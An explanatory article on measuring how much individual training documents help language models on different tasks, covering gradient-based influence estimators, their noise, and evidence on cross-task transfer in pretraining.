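# Does Training Data That Helps One Task Help Others? How the Value of Data Varies by Task in a General Model

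## What makes training data useful for a task

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers set its billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, by running the network over an enormous quantity of writing and correcting its predictions. The same parameters serve every use of the model, from translating a letter to repairing a computer program, so developers train on a mixture of web pages, code, mathematics, books and other material, and expect the mixture as a whole to produce a generally capable model. The effect of any one part of the mixture is much less obvious. A page of algebra may make the model better at algebra, and it may also make the model better at programming, slightly worse at it, or neither.

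### How a general model learns from text

Training text is split into tokens, fragments about as long as a short word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and one gives zero. The loss on a set of text is the average over its tokens, so lower is better. A fall of 0.03 means that the model assigns about 3 per cent more probability to the right tokens, on a geometric average.

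To reduce the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This change is called a gradient step, and the learning rate, written η, sets its length. Each step normally uses the average gradient over a batch of many examples. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Pythia models, an open family for research, which were trained for 143,000 steps with about two million tokens in each. The analysis was possible because Pythia's developers published 154 checkpoints for each model, which are copies of the parameters saved at different points in training.

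The domains of a training mixture are the kinds of text in it, and a domain's mixing weight is its share of the tokens. For example, the small corpus in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) has roughly 60 billion tokens, of which 40.2 per cent are filtered web pages, 11.9 per cent Reddit posts, 8.1 per cent books, 6.0 per cent Wikipedia articles and 4.2 per cent mathematical web pages. The rest includes news and scientific papers. If the total stays fixed, doubling the share of mathematical web pages would take about 2.5 billion tokens from other domains.

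Most of the training happens in pretraining, a long pass over broad text. Next comes mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as an intermediate stage on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with a falling learning rate, meant to improve chosen skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant, first by fine-tuning on example answers and later by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked. In two documented cases, mid-training used less than 2 per cent as many tokens as pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training, plus another 50 or 100 billion to train the model to handle long documents. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues,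 2026) describes nearly the same plan, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training.

Developers judge the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and they group these benchmarks by ability. Ettinger and colleagues report that the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model scores 96.2 on a benchmark of competition mathematics, where its predecessor OLMo 2 scored 49.2. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scores 30.9 and the older one 37.2, a decline that a single overall score would hide. The two models differ in much besides their data (the newer one reasons at length before it answers), so we can't tell from these scores which documents were responsible.

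### Useful for what, to which model, alongside what else

Whether a document is good training data depends on the task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a mathematical proof, a poem and a news article, which nobody can rank by quality without first saying what the ranking is for. The researchers also filtered one pool of web text in several ways, each time keeping the documents that most resembled the questions of one benchmark, and trained a model of 7 billion parameters on each selection. The model trained on data resembling HellaSwag, a test of picking the plausible continuation of a passage, scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 15.6 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The model trained on data resembling TriviaQA scored 50.4 on HellaSwag and 48.8 on TriviaQA.

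Quality filters that do not name a target task usually still have one. The filter behind DCLM-Baseline, a well-known web corpus, keeps pages that resemble a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instruction-following examples. Its developers chose those two sources by testing candidates on benchmarks. Nishida and colleagues try to avoid relying on a task by scoring each example by how far its gradient step moves the parameters towards their final values in the training run. This is useful for comparing early and late training on one scale, but it still uses the final model as a reference point, and closeness to the final parameters is not the same as performance.

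Some text, such as corrupted pages, is plausibly bad for every task, but showing this requires evidence from many tasks. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that about 16 per cent of the passages it examined in the Pile, an already curated collection, had negative value, and many of these were visibly noisy. But it measured value by the loss on the Pile's own held-out text, so the result doesn't show that these passages are bad for other tasks.

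The usefulness of an example depends on three things, including the target and the state of the model. If a model already predicts a passage almost perfectly, the gradient on that passage is close to zero and training on it again changes almost nothing. Text that is far too hard for the model can be equally unhelpful. In the experiments in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), examples that the model was not yet ready to learn were no more informative than noise. Size also matters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that a model with a training budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations does best on the top 3 per cent of its ranked web text, and a model with a thousand times the budget on the top 30 per cent. A document ranked 10 per cent of the way down the list is therefore worth keeping only for the larger model.

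The usefulness of training data also depends on the other data in the corpus. A tenth copy of an encyclopaedia article adds little to the first nine, and a textbook chapter may help only if the corpus also teaches its notation.

All this fits into one definition. Let L(T, θ) be the loss on target task T of a model with parameters θ. Start from θ and train on some body of data D, which gives parameters θ′. Then start again from θ and train on D together with the example x, which gives θ″. The data value of x is

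V(x; T, θ, D) = L(T, θ′) − L(T, θ″),

which is positive when x lowers the loss on the task. Beside the example itself the formula has three arguments, and leaving out any of them leaves the value undefined. The definition works equally well with a whole domain in place of x, or with a benchmark score in place of the loss, provided one reverses the sign.

Loss is usually the more practical choice because it registers changes far too small to turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also tracks task scores. They trained a model of about one billion parameters on code and compared 20 checkpoints on seven programming tasks. Loss on each task's reference solutions had a rank correlation with the scores of between 0.74 and 0.96 (on a scale from −1 to 1), compared with 0.25 to 0.54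 for loss on held-out training text. Using checkpoints from a single run can inflate the correlation for any measure that improves steadily during training. But this less easily explains the gap between the two kinds of loss, which favours measuring loss on the task itself.

### The gradient rule

In the simplest case, D is empty and training consists of one gradient step on x. Xing and colleagues score examples this way, measuring the loss on the task before and after the step. A short calculation predicts the change in loss without taking the step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives it as follows.

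Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on x, and g(T) for the gradient of the loss on the task, both at the current parameters θ. A step on x changes the parameters by −η g(x). For a small enough change, any smooth function changes by its gradient times the displacement, summed over the parameters. The change in the loss on the task is therefore approximately

−η g(T) · g(x),

where the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction the product is positive and the loss on the task falls. If they point in opposing directions the loss rises, and if they are at right angles it stays put.

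A model with two parameters illustrates the rule. Suppose the gradient on x is (2, 1), the gradient on task A is (1, 1), the gradient on task B is (−1, 1), and η is 0.01. For task A the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the loss on A falls by 0.03. For task B it is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so the loss on B rises by 0.01. The same example therefore helps one task and harms the other. Training on x lowers both parameters. Lowering the second reduces the loss on both tasks, but lowering the first reduces the loss on A and raises it on B, and x changes the first parameter more.

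In real models, which have billions of parameters, each example has a tiny effect. In Xing and colleagues' code model, the effect of training on a single example for one step had a standard deviation between roughly 0.0004 and 0.002, depending on the task and the example's programming language. These effects add up only because training has so many steps.

The rule is symmetric. One small step of plain gradient descent on x lowers the loss on z by about as much as such a step on z would lower the loss on x. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) points out this symmetry and uses it to select data. If such a step on algebra helps programming, then one on programming also helps algebra. The symmetry isn't guaranteed over long training, because both gradients keep changing.

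### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that the loss changes linearly along the step, so any curvature in the loss introduces error. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) gives the standard bound on this error, which is half the largest curvature along the step times the squared length of the step. In the example above, the step is (−0.02, −0.01), with squared length 0.0005. If the curvature is at most 10, the error is at most 0.0025, which is too small to change the sign of either prediction. Raising η to 0.1 makes the predicted changes ten times larger, a fall of 0.3 and a rise of 0.1, but makes the error bound a hundred times larger, 0.25. The step could then lower task B's loss even though the calculation predicts a rise.

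How much this matters in practice depends on how one uses the rule. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss. Wang and colleagues found that the rule's error was generally under 10 per cent on GPT-2, an early language model. *LCA* (2019), which adds up changes in loss over entire training runs, reports that the straight-line approximation is often inaccurate and replaces it with an average of gradients from the beginning, middle and end of each step. These findings are compatible, because a correlation can be high while every prediction is off by the same factor, and an error that is harmless in one step can accumulate over thousands.

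Curvature also makes the credit for x depend on the other examples in the batch. Under the straight-line rule, the examples' contributions add, so x gets the same credit whatever accompanies it. Wang and colleagues derive the correction, a term that grows with the overlap between the gradient on x and the gradients on the rest of the batch. Suppose task A's loss has a curvature of exactly 10 in every direction, and one step uses ten copies of x, with their gradients added rather than averaged. The straight-line rule predicts that the loss will fall by 0.3. It actually falls by 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, or 0.005 per copy, whereas a single x alone would have lowered it by 0.0275.

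The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, can matter just as much. Nearly all current language models use Adam or a relative of it, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients and also blends in earlier gradients. Suppose the first parameter has had large gradients, so Adam makes its part of the step ten times smaller. Ignoring the blending, the step on x now follows (0.2, 1) instead of (2, 1). Its dot product with task B's gradient, (−1, 1), is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, so training on x now helps B instead of harming it.

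Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, valued the same examples under plain gradient descent and under Adam by retraining a network on many subsets of the data with each optimiser. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. That probably exaggerates the difference, because values from repeated retraining are unstable even when the optimiser stays the same, as Wang and colleagues note. In another comparison, Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between values computed as if for plain gradient descent and the true changes under Adam. Even so, the value of data depends partly on the history of the run, which Adam keeps in its running averages.

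### Transfer and interference

Researchers call it transfer when training on data for one task improves another, and interference when it makes the other worse. Both ideas go back to multi-task learning, the practice of training one network on several tasks at once. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) showed that what a network learns for one task can help it with others, and also reported a case in which adding a task did harm. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases et al., 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive dot product of their gradients and interference as a negative one, which ties both terms to the gradient rule. In the worked example, x transfers to task A and interferes with task B.

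That definition describes a single moment in training, so it can't be relied on to predict the outcome of a whole run. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared the angle between two tasks' gradients with how much one task helped the other, and found no strong correlation. Harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely, and the weight given to the added task made a large difference. Transfer and interference here therefore mean the measured improvement or decline on a task, and the dot product is one explanation of how they arise.

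The developer of a general model, unlike that of a specialist model, has to consider whether the same data is useful for different tasks. If the gradients for algebra, programming and history mostly point the same way, one selection of data will suit them all, but if they are unrelated, any mixture will favour some tasks over others. The gradients change with every step, so agreement at one checkpoint may not last through training. Caruana advised against using one model for all the tasks when they conflict. For him, the purpose of training on many tasks was to improve the one that mattered, so worse performance on the others was acceptable. It is not acceptable in a general model, which must serve all the tasks.

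## How the usefulness of a training example is measured

The value of a training example is defined by comparing training with it to training without it. Measuring this in full for n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the whole corpus and one with each example left out. That is impractical for a large language model, so researchers use estimators that need fewer runs, a single run, or just one checkpoint. Each estimator relies on an assumption about how training behaves, and its scores can be wrong when that assumption fails.

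### Estimates from retraining

Write L(S) for the loss on the target task after training on a set of examples S. Leave-one-out retraining gives an example x in the corpus S the value

L(S without x) − L(S).

The leave-one-out value of a training example measures how much the example lowers the loss when a complete training run includes it along with the rest of the corpus. It therefore excludes any benefit that another example also provides. Suppose the corpus contains two copies of an article, and the loss is 3.0 with neither copy and 2.8 with one or both. Removing either copy alone leaves the loss at 2.8, so each has a value of zero, although removing both would raise the loss by 0.2.

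Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, shares the credit instead. Imagine adding the examples to an empty corpus one at a time, in a random order. The Shapley value of x is the average, over all possible orders, of

L(P) − L(P with x),

where P is the set of examples that came before x. Each copy of the article comes first in half of the orders and then earns the full 0.2. In the other half it earns nothing, so its value is 0.1, and the two copies together receive exactly the improvement they produce.

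Calculating an example's Shapley value exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the corpus, which is 2ⁿ models for n examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes both leave-one-out retraining and Shapley values as requiring a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models. Shapley values are therefore used mainly in forms that need less compute, such as the in-run version of Wang and colleagues, which divides the credit for each gradient step of a single training run among the examples. The Shapley value also averages over many orders in which the example is added early, when the corpus is still tiny. A developer with a trillion tokens may not care how useful the example would be in a corpus of a thousand tokens.

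Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, need far fewer runs. Researchers train models on a number of random subsets, record the loss on the target task each time, and fit a linear formula to the results:

L(S) ≈ α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if example i is in the subset and 0 if it is not. A negative β means that including the example tends to lower the loss, so −β is its estimated value. The formula assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the subset.

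Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, used datamodels to select pretraining data from about 217 million passages of web text. That was far too many passages to estimate the coefficients by regression on retrained models, so they used TRAK, which works from compressed gradients. They averaged each passage's coefficients over sample questions from the target task and kept the passages with the lowest averages. On four target tasks, models of 125 million parameters trained on these selections matched a larger model trained on random data with ten times the compute. The researchers then selected data for three tasks together and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On a varied set of other benchmarks, these matched models trained on random data with twice the compute.

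The selected passages often looked nothing like the task. For SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia excerpts, they included a garbled dictionary entry and an advertisement containing a question. Two standard filters for selecting text that resembles the target did not consistently beat random selection. In the experiments described earlier, selecting text that resembled HellaSwag or TriviaQA clearly helped, so the benefit may depend heavily on how one measures resemblance. Still, judging a document by its appearance is evidently a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

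### Estimates from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of leave-one-out retraining from one trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern neural networks in 2017. At the end of training, the average gradient over the corpus should be zero. Giving x a little extra weight ε adds ε g(x) to that average, and the parameters must move by about −ε H⁻¹ g(x) to bring it back to zero. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how every slope changes as every parameter moves. The resulting fall in the loss on the target task is proportional to

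g(T) · H⁻¹ g(x),

so this is the influence score of x. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that negative scores are the helpful ones.)

The inverse Hessian can change whether an example counts as helpful or harmful, as Adam's rescaling did in the earlier two-parameter example. If the loss in that example curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, H⁻¹ shrinks the first entry of x's gradient tenfold relative to the second, and x again helps task B instead of harming it.

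For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical version of the method approximates it. Even with an approximation, Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which seldom happens with language models, and it does not account for when the model saw each example.

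TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, drops the Hessian and follows the training run instead. It applies the gradient rule at a series of checkpoints and adds up the results:

Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(T) · gₜ(x),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t and gₜ is a gradient computed there. The inputs are the saved checkpoints and a gradient for every example at each of them. The sum leaves out curvature and interactions between examples, and it uses gradients from the checkpoints even if the model trained on x at some other moment. A popular descendant called LESS, from 2024, adjusts the gradients for the Adam optimiser and compares only their directions, because otherwise examples with very large gradients dominate the ranking.

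The one-step score, the before-and-after measurement that Xing and colleagues use, requires only one checkpoint:

L(T, θ) − L(T, θₓ),

where θₓ stands for the parameters after one update on x. Because this is a measured change, it includes the curvature along the step, which TracIn leaves out. But it says nothing about whether the gain survives the next thousand steps, or whether x would still help in a batch with other examples. It isn't always the cheapest option either, since every candidate requires a fresh evaluation on the target task. Xing and colleagues kept this manageable by using at most 200 problems per task.

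They also tested whether the scores were useful by scoring 20,000 code samples, then continuing training on either the better-scoring or the worse-scoring half for each task, with five repetitions. The better-scoring half generally gave better results across seven programming tasks. But most individual scores were close to zero, where the researchers found the difference between helpful and harmful samples "somewhat random". A one-step score is therefore more reliable for sorting large groups than for judging a single document.

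These estimators don't all measure the same thing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, distinguishes an example's effect when the data is reshuffled and the model retrained from its effect in one actual run. The two can differ because examples that come late in a run have more effect on the final model. Neither is quite a measure of what to train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on now, for instance if the model has already fully absorbed a document. The one-step score estimates an example's effect on the next training step, so it suits comparisons between stages of training. Bayesian influence functions and scores measured against a run's final parameters are used for similar comparisons.

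### Comparing the scores for two tasks

Every formula above contains the target task, either as a loss or as the gradient g(T), so a score is always relative to a target. In practice, that target is only a sample of the ability researchers care about. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) drew several sets of 2,000 evaluation prompts and repeated its analysis on each. The gap in influence scores between labelled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even the sign of the gap depended on which prompts were drawn.

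To find out whether the same data is useful for two tasks, researchers score one set of documents for both and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. With n documents and no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a document's two ranks. Suppose five documents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for algebra and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 for programming. The squared differences add up to 4, and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

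Ranks make it easier to compare tasks whose losses have different scales, but they do not show whether a document helps or harms a task. If three documents lower the loss on algebra by 3, 2 and 1 units and raise the loss on programming by 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation is 1, even though every document helps algebra and harms programming. A high rank correlation means that the same documents are relatively good for both tasks. That is enough for choosing among them, but it does not show that data that helps one task also helps the other.

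### Testing the estimators

Researchers usually test an estimator with the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, prove that influence functions and linear datamodels approximate the same quantity when interactions between examples are close to zero. In a simple classification problem that met this condition, both had correlations of at least 0.97 with leave-one-out retraining. Both did much worse on a small transformer learning addition modulo 97, where the linear datamodelling score was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.18 for linear datamodels. TracIn, another estimator, scored 0.17.

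A linear formula can fail when training examples interact. Suppose a textbook chapter and a guide to its notation are useless separately but together lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.8. The best linear fit to the four possible subsets gives each document a coefficient of −0.1, so it wrongly predicts that either one alone would lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues replace the linear formula with a kernel surrogate, which predicts the loss for a new subset from the losses for subsets already tried, giving more weight to those that differ from the new one by fewer examples. This surrogate can represent documents that help only in combination.

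On modular addition, the kernel surrogate scored 0.30, against 0.18 for the linear version, though with a standard deviation of 0.12 over five runs. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on a harder arithmetic task, and from 0.76 to 0.80 on a set of robot-control tasks where the linear version already did well. These gains are moderate. To obtain one score per example, the researchers average the surrogate's predictions over many subsets containing that example. This hides the interactions again, so the score can't show that an example is useful only together with the guide.

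Different families of estimators also disagree. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with three methods that score examples against a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as malice. One of the three, Concept Influence, also uses gradients and the inverse Hessian. Its correlation with influence functions was between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of four fine-tuning datasets, and lower on the fourth. The two methods without gradients agreed even less with influence functions.

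Schoenegger and Roth (2026) made a broader comparison in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, covering 12 methods, seven models and five datasets. They found negligible rank correlation between methods based on gradients and methods based on text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). Agreement appeared higher when they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within the same family of methods. Across families, only pairings of embedding and word-overlap methods exceeded 65 per cent. Even these figures may overstate agreement, because the direction of the prediction could be chosen separately for each test example, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as perfect agreement.

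The disagreement between methods matters more because no family is clearly right. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on three practical jobs and found that none was best overall. For choosing pretraining data, gradient similarity gave an average score of 47.56 on seven benchmarks but used 11 times as much computation as random selection. Simple keyword matching gave 47.49 with no extra computation, and random selection gave 46.73. For finding toxic examples, LESS scored 0.627 on an 8-billion-parameter model (where 1 is perfect), but only 0.372 once the data also contained safe refusals written in a similar style. The score of a classifier built to detect harmful text fell only slightly, from 0.827 to 0.817.

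Gradients were worth the extra computation for tracing facts to their sources. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the documents so that matching words no longer revealed the answer. With a model of one billion parameters, gradient similarity then placed 49 per cent of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 31 per cent for keyword matching. The right estimator thus depends on what it is used for, and a result about shared usefulness is more convincing if it holds under two unrelated estimators.

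### Random variation and what it does to correlations

The random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data, so a different seed gives a different model and different scores. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images. An image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

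Their own method, f-INE, tries to separate influence from this noise. At many points in a training run, it compares the target's gradient with the gradients of batches that include the example and of batches that don't, then measures how distinguishable the two sets of results are. LESS averages its comparisons, so it can miss an example that has a strong effect only occasionally. Panda and colleagues added 50 biased answers about a politician to a dataset and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 per cent of these answers, compared with 44 per cent for LESS.

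Over three seeds, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was also on average 64 per cent lower for f-INE scores than for LESS scores. This ratio becomes very large for examples whose mean score is near zero, so it may exaggerate the instability of the scores that matter most. But a ranking of a whole corpus also includes the near-zero examples, whose order is largely noise.

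Noise weakens correlations in a predictable way. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply a result that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let ρ be the correlation between an estimator's predictions and the true average results of retraining. With R runs on each subset of the data, the correlation one observes is about

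ρ / √(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of data. The median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, another early language model. If the true correlation is 0.5, a single run per subset would show about 0.24 for the image classifier and 0.42 for GPT-2. Five runs would raise these to 0.39 and 0.48. These ratios come from subsets that differ in many examples at once. The effect of one example is far smaller, so the noise around it is relatively much larger.

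A low correlation between the scores for two tasks may mean that the tasks need different data, or only that the scores are noisy. Repeat runs can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the algebra scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.4, as do the programming scores, while algebra scores from one seed have a correlation of 0.2 with programming scores from the other. Spearman's correction for noise in both sets of scores divides 0.2 by √(0.4 × 0.4), which gives 0.5. If the noise in the two runs is independent, the relation between the tasks is therefore moderate rather than weak.

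Using different seeds for the two tasks matters because, as Vary and colleagues note, the randomness of a single training run affects all test questions, so their errors are correlated. If both sets of scores come from one run, these shared errors can make the two tasks look more or less alike than they are. Repeating a one-step score at the same checkpoint gives practically the same number, so the repetition has to change the seed, the order of the data or the sample of test questions. This need not take much compute. Vary and colleagues could estimate the noise from two runs per subset and reproduce the standard five-run result with two to five times fewer retrainings.

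The most direct way to check whether data that helps with algebra also helps with programming is to select data by its algebra scores, train a model on it, and test the model on programming. This test also needs to be repeated, because chance alone can change the result. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three random selections from the same pool, its scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 59.4 to 60.9. Training on the data selected by the LESS method gave a score of 60.0, which is within that range.

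## How far data that helps one task helps others in pretraining

In pretraining, data that helps one task often helps closely related tasks too, but it helps many other tasks surprisingly little. Results are broadly similar from comparisons of influence scores and from experiments with selected training sets.

### One set of code samples, seven tasks

Xing and colleagues scored 20,000 code samples for seven programming tasks, with equal numbers of samples from ten languages, including Python, C++ and SQL. The model had 1.1 billion parameters and had already trained on 100 billion tokens of code, but not on these samples. Three of the tasks were versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in Python, Java and C++. The other four were MBPP (basic Python exercises), DS-1000 (data science in Python), CrossCodeEval (completing Python code that depends on other files) and Bird-SQL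 (database queries).

The rank correlation between the scores for two tasks was above 0.50 for every pair within the HumanEval family, and above 0.20 between HumanEval and Bird-SQL. Most other pairs showed no significant correlation. DS-1000 had negative correlations with the three versions of HumanEval, of −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26, so samples that were relatively good for HumanEval tended to be relatively bad for data science. HumanEval in Python had a clear correlation with HumanEval in C++ but little or no positive correlation with the other three Python tasks, so sharing a programming language evidently matters less than sharing a kind of problem.

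Samples in the same programming language as the task were also no better on average, but their scores varied more. On the Python version of HumanEval, Python samples had a mean score of −0.00028, the lowest of the ten languages (a negative score means the loss rose). C++ samples had the lowest mean on the C++ version, and SQL samples had the lowest on Bird-SQL. On HumanEval in Python, the standard deviation was 0.00104 for Python samples and 0.00052 for Markdown, a format for documentation. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 11 per cent of the Python samples would lower the loss by more than 0.001, compared with about 1 per cent of the Markdown samples. A developer who wants a model to write better Python therefore gains little from adding Python files at random and much more from choosing the right ones.

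Most of the mean scores were negative, even though training on code plainly improves programming. The measurement method is probably the reason. A step on one sample also moves the parameters in directions specific to that sample, which tends to raise the loss slightly. In a normal batch, these movements partly cancel. One-step scores can therefore understate how much a sample contributes when the model trains on it alongside others over a long run.

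Because most scores were close to zero, noise may be hiding weak relations between some of the apparently unrelated tasks, but it does not explain the negative correlations as easily. The high correlations within HumanEval may be inflated, because the three versions pose the same problems and one larger model, CodeLlama-34B, wrote the reference solutions for all three. For the other tasks, the researchers used the benchmarks' own answers. The results also come from a small model trained only on code. The rankings for a single task shift between checkpoints, so the disagreement between tasks might look different at another stage of training.

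### Shared methods and separate facts

A similar pattern had already appeared in larger, general models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions to score five million documents for 80 questions per model. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple mathematics problems. The smaller model was tested on two-step arithmetic and the slope of a line, and the larger one on slopes and linear equations.

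A document's influence on one slope question was a good predictor of its influence on slope questions with different numbers. Documents' influence was correlated in this way across questions of the same type in three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. It was mostly uncorrelated across different types of mathematical question, and across different factual questions.

This is probably because a method applies to many questions, while a fact applies to only a few. For slope questions, highly ranked documents often contained the formula for a slope or computer code that calculates one. With the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of factual questions, compared with 7 per cent of mathematical questions. Control questions that looked mathematical but needed no reasoning mostly showed no agreement, so similar wording was not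 the main cause of it. But Ruis and colleagues attribute some of the agreement to how the models lay out their steps.

Code was overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for mathematics. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, supplied about ten times its expected share of the top documents. The Python samples had a similarly wide spread. The kind of data most relevant to a task seems to contain both the best and the worst examples for it.

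These scores are estimates for easy questions, and they cover 2.5 billion tokens from a much larger corpus, so they may miss rare documents with a strong influence. They also ignore any effect of a document on the model's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Still, the disagreement between tasks also appears with another method and an earlier generation of models. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* (2019), Wang, Hula and colleagues compared many ways of pretraining small sentence-reading models and found that correlations between target tasks were often low or negative.

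### Selecting a training set for one benchmark

Influence scores estimate the effect of one document at a time, but a developer needs to know what happens after training on billions of selected tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* measured this with benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The method computes text embeddings of the target benchmark's training questions and of ten million sampled web documents, then ranks the documents by similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank on any question. The researchers then train a small classifier to recognise the top 10 per cent of the sample, use it to rate the full pool of 24 trillion tokens, and keep the highest-rated tenth of the tokens.

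When the researchers targeted ten benchmarks together, selecting documents by their best rank for any question gave an average score of 62.2, while selecting them by their average similarity to all the questions gave 58.2. A collection of documents that each closely suited some question was thus better for the ten tasks than one of documents that moderately suited all the questions.

The HellaSwag and TriviaQA selections described earlier are two of ten, one for each benchmark. The researchers trained each model on 140 billion tokens and tested it on all ten benchmarks. The table gives the scores for five of the benchmarks. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and WinoGrande contains sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve.

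| Data selected for | ARC-Easy | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 72.3 | 27.4 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 25.7 | 58.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 28.7 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 69.2 | 27.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 21.7 | 54.6 |
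| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 79.7 | 48.9 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

On every benchmark, the data selected for it gave the best score, or one within the normal variation between runs. The contrast was sharpest on MMLU, where the score was 53.0 with data selected for MMLU and 28.7 with data selected for HellaSwag, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The small training budget probably exaggerates this contrast, because a model at this scale is just beginning to be able to answer MMLU questions. With ten times as many tokens, even unselected data gave 54.6.

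Certain groups of tasks benefit from much the same data, but there is little agreement between some of the groups. Across the ten single-target models, scores on HellaSwag had a rank correlation of 0.95 with scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense. The correlation was 0.81 between ARC-Easy and MMLU, but −0.19 between HellaSwag and MMLU, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models.

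Factual recall benefited least from data selected for other tasks. A model trained on unselected data scored 33.7 on TriviaQA, and selecting data for eight of the nine other benchmarks lowered this to between 15.6 and 25.7. The exception was WebQuestions, which also tests factual recall. In contrast, selecting for six of the nine other benchmarks raised the score on ARC-Easy. The average score across all ten benchmarks was higher than with unselected data for half of the benchmarks selected for, and lower for the other half.

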